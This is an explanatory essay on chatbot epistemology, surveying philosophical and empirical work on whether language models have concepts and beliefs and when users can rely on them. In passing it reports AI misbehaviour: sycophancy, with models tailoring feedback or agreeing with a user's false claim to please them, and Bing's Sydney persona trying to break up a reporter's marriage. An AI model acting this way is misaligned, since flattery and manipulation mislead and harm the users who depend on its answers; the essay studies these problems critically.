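# Chatbot Epistemology: How Language Models Form and Express Beliefs, and When They Can Be Relied On

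## What does chatbot epistemology study, and what must a reader know first?

Chatbot epistemology studies how far people can rely on what chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tell them, and whether the chatbots themselves take anything to be true. Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what it takes to know something and when a person has good grounds for believing it.

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed chatbot epistemology as a new research area in her article *Chatbot Epistemology*, published in *Social Epistemology* in June 2025. She gives researchers five tasks: investigate epistemic risks (the ways chatbots can damage what people know and how they reason), assess what different models can and cannot do, recommend improvements, work out what regulation the systems need, and educate non-specialists, including academics and policymakers. Much of the article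 goes beyond knowledge in the narrow sense to cover digital privacy, chatbots as companions, and the manipulation of users. She compares users to a frog in slowly heating water, because she thinks each problem grows so gradually that users don't notice they are losing their autonomy. Her 2024 draft of the same title opens with the frog and raises most of the same worries, but she added the call for a new field later.

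The name "chatbot epistemology" has not spread far. The Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective (SERRC, 2025) published two pieces with the phrase in their titles that autumn, by Steven Gubka and Eric Berg. Both pieces respond to Schneider, who thanks Gubka and Berg in her acknowledgements, so the circle using the name is small. Most of the work uses other labels, and a reader who searches only for Schneider's phrase will miss nearly all of it. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* (Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, 2024) had already discussed trust in chatbots and their opacity. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025), which appeared in the same journal as Schneider's paper three months earlier, examines how AI influences the way people revise their beliefs. In February 2026, philosophers met at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026). *The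 Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey, treats belief as one topic among many in the philosophy of mind and language.

### The deficits on Schneider's list

Schneider starts from faults that AI researchers had already documented. The best known is hallucination, in which a model presents a plausible but false statement as fact. She suspects that hallucination is inherent to the technology, because the systems extrapolate from patterns in their training data, and she notes that attempts to stop it have only partly worked.

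The black box problem is that a user sees the question and the answer but not the process between them. Even the engineers who built the system can usually explain that process only in general terms. One of Schneider's examples is from March 2025, when a team at the AI company Anthropic traced part of the computation by which a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, solved a simple sum. The steps differed from both those the team expected and those the model gave when asked how it had reached the answer. The team warned that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

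Sycophancy means fitting answers to the user's views or wishes at the expense of truth. Schneider traces it to the use of human feedback in training, which can reward agreement, and cites another Anthropic experiment. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for feedback on arguments, mathematics and poetry. They made each request once neutrally and once with the user's preference stated, then counted how often stating the preference made the feedback more positive. A score of 85% means the feedback became more positive for 85% of the passages. The design is useful because only the user's stated preference changes between the two requests.

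Schneider also argues that models pick up prejudices from the human text they learn from. Her main evidence for this is less direct because it comes from an image generator, Stable Diffusion. An analysis of more than 5,000 of its pictures found that it amplified racial and gender stereotypes. The last item on her list is erratic behaviour. In February 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego, Sydney, and tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Such episodes have since become rarer. Schneider takes this as a sign that companies can train them away, but she thinks upgrades could bring new ones.

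Schneider wrote mainly about the models available in August 2024, and some of the problems she listed have changed more than others since then. How often a chatbot hallucinates can change with every release, so a figure for GPT-4 is weak evidence about its successors. Opacity and the tendency to agree with users are harder to change because they stem from the size of the networks and the way companies train them. She insists that any verdict should be relative to a particular system.

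She deliberately leaves open whether models have beliefs. In two notes she explains that she uses "belief" and "concept" only loosely for models, since some philosophers would withhold both words from a system that lacks genuine understanding, a body or consciousness. This is reasonable in an article meant to warn users, but how we should understand several of the deficits she describes depends on whether models have beliefs. A sycophantic model might register that an argument is bad and praise it anyway, or it might not register this at all, and the two cases would need different remedies. Whether models have beliefs is therefore the field's first question, and to approach it readers need to know roughly what goes on inside them.

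### How a chatbot produces a sentence

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which is a neural network. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. The model's basic operation is to take in text and compute what is likely to come next. Millière and Buckner discuss the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", which linguists use to test such models.

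The system first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the five words here is one token. The network then replaces each token with a list of numbers. At this stage, the list for "cabinet" is the same whether the text is about furniture or government.

These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them, mainly through attention. For each token, the network computes a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it, giving more weight to those that matter more in the context. This is how the information that "keys" is plural can reach the position of "cabinet", three words later. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer. Researchers call an internal state a representation of something when it carries information about that thing and the system uses it as a source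 of that information.

From the last activation the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | The, keys, to, the, cabinet)

A good model gives "are" a far higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds.

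The weights get their values in two stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over a vast body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and computer code, and have it predict each next token. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If that token is "are", the error is about 0.7 if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This error doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so false sentences affect the weights in the same way as true ones.

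The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses sample conversations, human rankings of competing answers, and automatic rewards, such as for solving a math problem correctly. At this stage, developers can make honesty an explicit aim, alongside helpfulness and avoiding harm, but raters can reward only what looks honest to them.

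Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot reason or believe because it merely predicts words. The inference is flawed because post-training optimises the model for things other than prediction, and because the goal that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. A network might get better at predicting text about chess by storing openings or by keeping track of the board, and we can find out which only by studying the trained network. Rejecting the inference removes a reason for denying that models have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they have any.

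In an ordinary chat, the model's weights stay fixed, but the text in its context window changes. The context window holds the text that the model can take into account at one time, including the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has added. An instance is a model together with the particular text in its window. Two instances of the same model can give opposite answers to the same question, which makes it harder to say what "the model" believes.

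Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents from outside the model and places them in its context window before it answers. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural or whether a statement is true.

### Belief, justification and testimony

A belief is a state of taking something to be true. Someone who believes that the keys are in the drawer will look there first, say so if asked, and be surprised if the drawer is empty. The person has the belief before doing any of this and may never put it into words. Beliefs vary in strength, and a degree of belief is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person takes something to be true. A forecaster who is fairly confident of rain might have a degree of belief of 0.8.

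A token's probability is the model's estimate of how likely that token is to come next in a text. Like a degree of belief, it is a number between 0 and 1, so it is easy to confuse the two. After "The Mona Lisa dates from", a model might give "1503" a low probability simply because "the" is also a natural continuation, as in "the early sixteenth century". That low probability doesn't imply doubt about the date. Researchers do try to extract degrees of belief from token probabilities, but they can't simply treat one as the other.

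A true belief is not necessarily knowledge. Schneider gives the example of a man under a delusion who believes, without any evidence, that there is a coffeehouse on Union Street, and sends a friend there. By chance, one opened on that street the day before. The man's belief is true, but he didn't know it was true because he lacked justification, which means good grounds for a belief. A chatbot that makes up a date and happens to get it right is in much the same position as this man when someone relies on it for guidance.

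Philosophers disagree about what good grounds are. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields truths. On this view, people who see a cup in front of them are justified in believing it is there because eyesight is usually right about such things, even if they don't know how vision works. Access internalism holds that only reasons the believer is aware of can justify a belief. The two views call for different evidence about a chatbot. A reliabilist wants the model's track record on the kind of question being asked, and the choice of kind matters because the same model may be excellent on capital cities and poor on minor court cases. An access internalist wants the user to understand something of how the answer was produced, or at least to have good reason to trust an expert who does. Schneider thinks that both demands are worth making and that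 the chatbots she examined met neither. She also thinks that a good verdict on one version would not automatically apply to the next.

People learn most of what they know from others. Philosophers call this source testimony, whether it comes from a witness in court, a textbook, a doctor or a stranger giving directions. An essay in Communications of the ACM defines testimony as any act of telling from one person to another, by which a chatbot can testify only if it is a person. Another option is to class chatbots with instruments such as thermometers, which people also use to form beliefs. Heersmink and colleagues lean toward this view but note that users can ask a chatbot follow-up questions and challenge what it tells them, which they cannot do with a thermometer. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 Virginia Tech master's thesis, proposes a compromise in which an AI system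 is treated, where appropriate, as if it were a human testifier for the purpose of answering questions in social epistemology.

### What it believes, what it says, and what a user may believe

In March 2023, Richard Heersmink asked Google Search and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. Google answered 1503, which Heersmink and colleagues give as correct, while ChatGPT answered 1802. One question to one early chatbot proves little about accuracy, but the example helps distinguish three questions that discussions of chatbots often treat as one.

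What the model believed depends on the state of its network. Its activations may have carried the right date, and something went wrong on the way to the output. It may have learned the wrong date in training. Or it may have had no settled date, and "1802" was just a plausible way to complete the sentence. The output would be identical in all three cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as probes or the model's replies to many rewordings of the question.

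When a guide in the Louvre gives a date, she makes an assertion, which means that she vouches for its truth and visitors can blame her if she is wrong. The fact that a chatbot produced "1802" doesn't settle whether it made an assertion in this sense, or whether its output expresses a belief or only has the form of a sentence that would express one.

The third question is what a user may believe on the strength of a chatbot's answer, and resolving the other two doesn't settle it. A thermometer has no beliefs and asserts nothing, yet people rightly rely on it. The man with the imaginary coffeehouse sincerely believed what he said, but he was a worthless source. So people might be able to learn from chatbots even if chatbots have no beliefs, and a model with stable beliefs could still be a poor guide. In practice, people confuse these questions. Heersmink and colleagues observe that the more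 users credit a chatbot with human qualities, the more they tend to trust its answers, whether or not the answers deserve it.

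## Do language models have concepts?

A concept is a general idea, such as DOG, that a thinker can reuse in many thoughts. Nobody can believe that dogs bark without some idea of what a dog is, so a model without concepts could hardly have beliefs. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it takes to have a concept, but most accounts combine some of the same four requirements.

One requirement is sorting. A person who has the concept DOG can usually tell dogs from cats, although few everyday concepts have a definition that people could use to sort things this way. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance. Her prototype theory holds that people organise a category around its most typical members. Another requirement is inference.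 Someone who hears that Rex is a dog should be able to conclude that Rex is an animal. A concept must also combine with others. As Millière and Buckner point out, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Finally, the concept DOG has to connect to dogs themselves and not only to the word "dog".

People can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. Someone who has read widely about barley may reason well about it but fail to recognise it in a field. Language models also meet some requirements better than others. They group words much as people do, but they sometimes misapply concepts they can define. Philosophers disagree about whether the models' words are about anything at all.

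### Representations and look-up tables

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that some of a model's behaviour depends on representations, although models sometimes work like look-up tables. A look-up table pairs inputs with outputs and gives back only what someone has put into it, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. If a model only retrieved stored text in this way, the question of whether it has concepts would not arise.

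He uses "representation" more strictly than many engineers, who apply it to almost anything between input and output. On his account an internal state R represents a feature z if it meets four conditions. First, R carries information about z:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) > 0

Here H(R) measures how unpredictable R is, and H(R | z) measures how unpredictable R remains to someone who knows z. The system must also be able to use this information, using it must enable behaviour that still works when circumstances change slightly, and R must be part of the mechanism that causes the behaviour. A street map of Toronto meets all four conditions for a driver who navigates by it. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the driver does depends on that information.

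Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on millions of transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts list moves such as A4 and E6, but not the rules or the layout of the board. At its best, the network made legal moves 99.99% of the time. The team then retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, even though many of the positions were missing from its new training data.

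His other example is a colour experiment by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a text-trained GPT model sixty pairs of colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they scrambled the pairs at random. When they instead rotated the whole colour space, which gave every code a new name but kept the distances between colours the same, the model scored 36%. It is unlikely to have memorised the rotated pairs. The model still failed on most of the colours, though the scoring was strict and would have marked "wine" wrong where the answer was "dark red".

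Critics have proposed a looser kind of retrieval, in which the model groups similar inputs. A translation program that has stored "kitten" with the French *chaton* could then handle the new word "kitty", because the two words share pairs of letters. Yetman replies that such a program represents letter pairs, so the proposal is a version of his view. That is fair, but it means a program can meet his standard by representing only spelling, and nobody would say such a program has the concept of a kitten. Yetman takes no position on whether models have concepts. To show that they do, researchers would have to find out what the models' representations are about.

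Behaviour alone can't show whether a system is using an internal map or following a simple rule. Yetman imagines Maha, who picks up her children from school by a route she has never driven. She may have used a map or turned right at every corner until the school appeared. Researchers can look inside a network by training a probe on its activations, keeping the probe small so that it can't compute more than the network could. They then change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match. Nanda and colleagues did this with Othello-GPT, using a probe that could read whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the network's predicted moves fitted the altered board.

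Templeton and colleagues applied a related method to a commercial chatbot, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found a pattern of activation for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the pattern at ten times its original strength, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even said it was the bridge. Strengthening a pattern for brain science changed the model's choice of the most interesting science from physics to neuroscience. An internal state that a model reuses across topics, with effects that fit its content, is much closer to a concept than a pair of letters is. Failed interventions are harder to interpret, because a network may have a second mechanism that produces the same behaviour.

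### Is the word "elm" about elms?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. Text gives it only the form of language, and they define meaning as the relation between that form and what speakers intend to communicate. They imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders from patterns in the messages. The imitation fails when the other islander faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, because the octopus has never come across a bear or a stick. The octopus could also learn that "elm" tends to appear near "leaf" and "disease", but by their argument nothing in the messages would link the word to the trees.

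As Yetman notes, Bender and Koller also claim that a text-only system would have to memorise infinitely many responses to handle unfamiliar inputs. The Othello results count against that claim but not against the argument about meaning, since a network could track how moves relate to one another without any link to a real board.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, or how the idea relates to a thinker's other ideas. People have good concepts of unicorns, so contact with the thing can't always be necessary. By this standard a chatbot does well with "elm". The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but a chatbot can explain that elms are trees that lose their leaves in winter, and how those leaves differ from a beech's.

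But conceptual role doesn't settle which trees the word "elm" is about. Suppose another planet has a different species that looks the same, gets the same diseases and is described in the same way in the inhabitants' books. A model trained on those books would relate "elm" to other ideas in the same way, but its word would surely be about the other species. Piantadosi and Hill's reply is more convincing for a word such as "prime", because understanding it is mostly a matter of understanding how it relates to other ideas.

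In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen draw on a philosophical tradition that Putnam helped to found. Putnam's "elm" referred to elms even though he couldn't recognise one, because he had learned the word from a community in which other people could. The text that models learn from has a similar history, since people wrote "elm" because of elms. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for a model's words to refer as well. Their view accounts for the case of the other planet, because the two models' uses of "elm" trace back to different trees. It would also allow a model to refer to elms while getting most of the facts about them wrong.

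A parrot that repeats "elm" also copies a word with a history, but few people would say it is talking about trees. Something about the speaker must matter too, and it isn't clear what that is or whether models have it. Even if a model can refer to elms, that doesn't settle whether it meets the other requirements for having the concept. Putnam, for example, could refer to elms with only a thin concept of them.

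### Schneider's "crowdsourced neocortex"

Schneider's account of models' concepts fits the conceptual-role view. She calls today's models a "crowdsourced neocortex", after the outer part of the brain that supports language and thought. She thinks they have absorbed so much human writing that their map of concepts has come to resemble that of the people who produced it. A model represents DOG through weighted connections to whatever people usually associate with dogs. On her account, a chatbot might claim to be conscious even if it isn't, because it has learned the connections people make when they talk about consciousness.

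If a concept is defined by its connections to other concepts, changing some of those connections may change the concept, and the change may spread to all the others. Philosophers call this holism. Schneider raises this issue for networks that spread each concept over many weights, where changing even a few parameters can change the entire conceptual structure. She suspects this is partly why experts find models so hard to interpret. Taken strictly, holism would also mean that no two models, and no two people, ever share a concept.

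If a concept consists of all its connections, it changes whenever one of them does. Whether the change is large enough to matter is an empirical question, and the evidence on this is more reassuring. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) tracked an open model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of its training. The match between the model's word groupings and human categories reached about 80% of its final level within the first tenth of training. It kept improving slowly over hundreds of thousands of further updates, even as the layer with the best match moved from 29 to 23. The broad groupings therefore survived continued changes to the weights. Two people may need only similar concepts to understand each other, and similar concepts may also be enough for comparing models.

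### How closely the map matches the human one

If Schneider is right, a model should group words much as people do. Shani and colleagues tested this on more than 40 open models with data from classic psychology experiments, in which people had judged how well 1,049 items fit into 34 categories, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. The team used a clustering program to sort the lists of numbers that each model computes for the words into as many groups as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, the models averaged about 0.45 at their input layers and about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.60.

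The models did far worse on typicality. The team ranked items by how close they lay to their category name and compared that order with human ratings. A model that matched the human ratings would place "robin" closer than "penguin" to "bird". The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the kind that chatbots use. This is a narrow test, because a model could store typicality in a form that the distance between two words doesn't capture.

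Shani and colleagues also argue that models sacrifice rich meaning for efficient compression. They score a grouping by adding its complexity to the spread within its groups:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group C gives about which item X it is. Eight items in two groups of four give 1 bit, while eight items in groups of one give 3. The number β sets how much weight spread gets. A lower L means a more efficient grouping, and the models' groupings scored lower than the human categories throughout. But the comparison seems to favour the models. Human categories have no number lists of their own, so the distances have to come from a model, and the clustering program forms its groups to keep such distances small.

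The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about models that learn from images as well as text. It reports that they can spontaneously develop human-like representations of objects.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes comparing grounded and ungrounded systems on concepts for which contact with the world ought to matter. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people rated about 4,442 words with how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated them. Seven of the 18 rating scales had no direct link to the senses, such as the scale for how exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, for instance how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five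 concerned movement.

The team then checked whether a model's ratings differed from a person's more than two people's ratings differed from each other. On the seven non-sensory scales, 16 of 28 comparisons showed no sign of a larger difference. On the sensory scales 4 of 24 showed none, and on the movement scales 2 of 20, and all six of those were GPT-4's. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images gave ratings closer to people's on vision-related scales. Training on images can't fully explain GPT-4's lead, though, because Gemini had also trained on them.

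These gaps don't show that a model lacks the concept FLOWER. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born with limited vision represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. Some of the missing information may be easy to supply. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' sensory and movement judgements. The training gave the models more numbers about how people experience flowers, without any new contact with flowers themselves.

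### Concepts that models can define but misapply

When a student defines a haiku correctly, a teacher can reasonably assume that she will recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this works for people: they misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks that haikus follow a 5-8-5 pattern will get all her examples wrong in the same way. A small set of questions S can therefore act as a keystone, which means that no person answers all of them correctly without understanding the concept. Let f(x) be a model's verdict on whether x is a valid case and f*(x) the correct verdict. The model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if

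f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

The team tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were given, which the team reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly answered that they didn't rhyme.

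The models might have had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples of a concept and then asked them, in a separate query, whether the examples fit it. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini about 1.5%. The team concludes that incoherence is part of the problem. Incoherence can't be the main problem for DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but failed 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

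People might fail some of these tasks too. The team responds with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but scores from human volunteers would be better evidence. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Whatever the exact percentages, a correct definition on an exam is weaker evidence that a model has the concept than that a person does.

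The concept of belief is a useful test because a person can believe something false but can't know it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. When a user says they believe something false, a model can correct the claim but should still acknowledge that the user believes it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the user's belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

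A model that scores 14.4% may still have the concept of belief. On the *Belief in the Machine* leaderboard for the 2024 version, models scored 80.7% on questions about other people's beliefs and 54.4% on questions about the user's own. Believing is the same state whoever does it, so a model without the concept should do badly on both. Post-training may have taught models to correct users who state falsehoods, and they may do so even when asked only what the user believes. If so, the low scores understate the models' grasp of belief, unlike GPT-4o's definition of a rhyme scheme, which made its grasp of rhyme look better than it was.

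## What would it take for a language model to have a belief?

A system could have concepts without having beliefs. Someone with the concepts COUNTRY and SOUTH can wonder which country lies south of Rwanda without taking any answer to be true. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan uses this question to argue that a language model on its own never takes an answer to be true.

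In Shanahan's example, Alice asks her friend Bob and BOT, an imaginary chatbot, which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer "Burundi". Alice might say that both knew the answer. Shanahan accepts this as casual talk, like saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park. But the model inside BOT has only computed which words are likely to come next, and knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan compares this with a nursery rhyme, in which a model can compute that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" even though those words don't state a fact.

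The rhyme shows that the two kinds of knowledge differ, but a model might still have both. Shanahan therefore needs the stronger claim that nothing inside a bare model can be sensitive to whether its words are true. He supports this partly by pointing out that the model does the same thing in every case, completing a sentence about Neil Armstrong just as it completes one about Frodo Baggins. He also argues that a system has a belief about the world only if it can revise that belief in light of evidence from the world, which a bare model can't consult.

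He uses "bare model" to mean the network and its weights, without the software around them. He leaves open whether a larger system containing a language model could have beliefs. He thinks attributing beliefs to a whole chatbot at least makes sense, although a simple one like BOT doesn't qualify. The attribution is more compelling if the system regularly checks trustworthy websites and corrects itself. He suggests it would also be less problematic if a system described a picture, checked its description and learned from its mistakes. He is still cautious about a robot that could fetch a sponge to clear up a spill, because it used language for so little. When he wrote, most public chatbots couldn't look anything up. Many can now search the web or run a program and read the result, so they are closer to the systems for which he left the question open than to BOT.

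### Why the training goal doesn't settle the question

Shanahan's argument is a case of the redescription fallacy, because it moves from the model's task to a conclusion about its inner workings. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply with the example of an investor who may care only about profit but still has beliefs about companies, because she needs those beliefs to make a profit. Similarly, tracking the truth might help a network predict text. A network that carries the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda can use it to predict words in articles about border crossings, trade and the weather.

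Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare training with evolution in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants, whether or not their beliefs were true. But people track the truth in at least some areas, because doing so helped their ancestors survive.

As Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge, though, some environments don't reward accurate beliefs, and in others a creature does better with fixed responses than by learning. Text prediction only partly rewards accuracy. If most writers repeat a myth, a network makes smaller errors by giving the myth a high probability than by favouring the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also admit that a sceptic could accept that networks track something like truth and still deny that this gives them a model of the world. That objection is closer to Shanahan's other worry.

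The philosopher Grace Helton made that worry more precise in 2018 by arguing that people have a belief only if they can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reply in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that models can learn from the text in front of them, even though their weights stay fixed during a conversation. If a chatbot reads that a company has a new director, it can use the new name for the rest of the conversation. It loses the information afterwards, but people forget things too. This seems enough to meet Helton's condition. Whether it meets Shanahan's depends on where the text came from, since the result of a program the chatbot has just run is better evidence about the world than a user's unsupported claim.

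### Interpretationism

Interpretationism, whose best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs if the best way to make sense of its behaviour is to treat it as a rational agent. An interpreter works out beliefs and desires together. The desires are the goals the system's actions promote, and the beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. If a woman opens a drawer on her way out, we might suppose she wants her keys and believes they are in there. On this view it doesn't matter how her brain produced the action, and the inner workings of a chatbot wouldn't matter either.

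A chatbot's behaviour must be rich enough to need explaining in terms of beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that being limited to text does not rule this out, because a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires. They find more striking evidence in coding agents, which use a language model to carry out programming tasks over many steps. Such an agent might plan a repair, edit several files, run a test and change its plan when the test fails. It is natural to say that the agent first believed the fault was in one file and later that it was in another.

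There are also reasons to be cautious about attributing beliefs to an agent. The user sets its goal, and it typically starts each session with no memory of the last. Its behaviour also depends on several stages of training and several sets of instructions, which may not give it coherent desires. Taking goals from someone else seems the least serious of these problems, since an employee who does what her manager asks still has beliefs about the job. A lack of coherent desires is more serious, because an interpretationist can't attribute beliefs without them.

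Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to attribute the answers to one agent with one view of the world. They suggest two possible responses. One is to treat each conversation as a separate agent. The other is to say that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its words vary more than its beliefs do.

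This second response shows why interpretationism is hard to apply to chatbots. Suppose a user seems sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot agrees. It may believe this and want to inform the user, or it may believe that the capital is Canberra and want to please. Both explanations fit the answer, and an interpreter can always keep attributing a belief despite contrary evidence by attributing a different desire. With other people, we can draw on their other actions and on what we know about human wants. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, we share no evolutionary or cultural history with language models, so we have less evidence for choosing between such explanations. We could ask the chatbot repeatedly without hinting at an answer. If it said "Canberra" every time, the second explanation would look better, but only because its answers were stable when the question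 contained no hint.

### Dispositionalism

According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to behave as if it were true. Similarly, a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the view as a close relative of interpretationism and cite the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus as a defender. A dispositionalist can ask how a system would behave in a wide range of situations without first asking which explanation of its behaviour is best.

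A chatbot would therefore have to be fairly consistent. If it believed that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it should give that answer however the user phrased the question, and mark a pupil wrong for writing "Hamburg". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, describe how a model could fail to do this by completing "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". The first answer would then show little more than a disposition to complete one sentence correctly.

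Nobody is perfectly consistent, so a dispositionalist has to decide how much consistency is enough for belief. Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends a version of dispositionalism for people, thinks that belief depends on how closely someone fits a typical pattern, and that some cases have no simple yes-or-no answer. His view suits chatbots that get a fact right under most wordings of a question but not all. The pattern also includes inner experience, such as feeling surprised on finding out that the belief is false. If a chatbot matched the outward part of the pattern without having any experiences, it would be unclear whether it had the belief.

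The main difficulty for dispositionalism is that the same belief leads to different behaviour in people who want different things. A dishonest dealer who believes a watch is fake treats it as real in front of customers. A chatbot that a user has asked to play a flat-earther may talk consistently as if the earth were flat for a hundred messages. A dispositionalist can make exceptions for lying and playing a part, but to apply them we would have to know what the chatbot was trying to do. Interpretationists had the same problem with the chatbot that agreed about Sydney.

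### Representationalism and its four criteria

The dishonest dealer and an honest colleague may both believe that the watch is fake, even though they tell customers different things. According to representationalism, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, they share an internal state. On this view, a system believes a claim if it has a state that represents that claim and plays the right part in producing behaviour.

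Goldstein and Levinstein expect this account to be easier to apply to models than interpretationism, because researchers can inspect and alter a network's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein add that the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on models. To find out how likely a forecaster thinks rain is, we could ask her to announce a probability x and pay her, in dollars,

1 − (1 − x)² if it rains, and 1 − x² if it doesn't.

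A person whose degree of belief is 0.8 can expect 84 cents on average if she announces 0.8, but only 80 cents if she claims to be certain, so her best policy is to report her belief honestly. A model can't receive the money, and there is little reason to think it would care if it could.

They therefore propose looking for an internal marker that distinguishes true sentences from false ones and that the model uses to determine what it writes. They set four criteria for treating such a marker as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

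**Accuracy.** A probe that reads the marker should mostly find true beliefs on questions where we would expect the model to have them, because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and false ones seldom would. The model doesn't have to be right about everything. Someone interpreting an unknown language would also start with simple topics, such as whether it is raining, before harder ones like monetary policy. A model trained on carefully chosen lies could reasonably believe many falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that testing whether its beliefs were reasonable might be philosophically better, but they prefer accuracy because it is much easier to check. Failing this test therefore counts against the model having beliefs only if it had good information to learn from.

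**Coherence.** If the marker shows that the model takes "Paris is in France" to be true, it should also show that the model takes "Paris is not in France" to be false. It should give the same result when researchers reword a sentence, and it should work for combined sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If the marker comes in degrees, those degrees should roughly follow the laws of probability.

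Coherence isn't enough to identify a belief, as Levinstein and Herrmann show with a short argument. Let x be a statement and C(x) the claim that people commonly believe it. Then

Pr(x and C(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-C(x)) = 1

because the second claim is the exact negation of the first. A marker for "true and commonly believed" could therefore pass this test just as well as a marker for "true". So could one that tracked the opinions of a crank, provided the crank was consistent. Accuracy would expose the crank, but it can't easily separate truth from common belief, because researchers can test it only with statements whose truth they have already settled.

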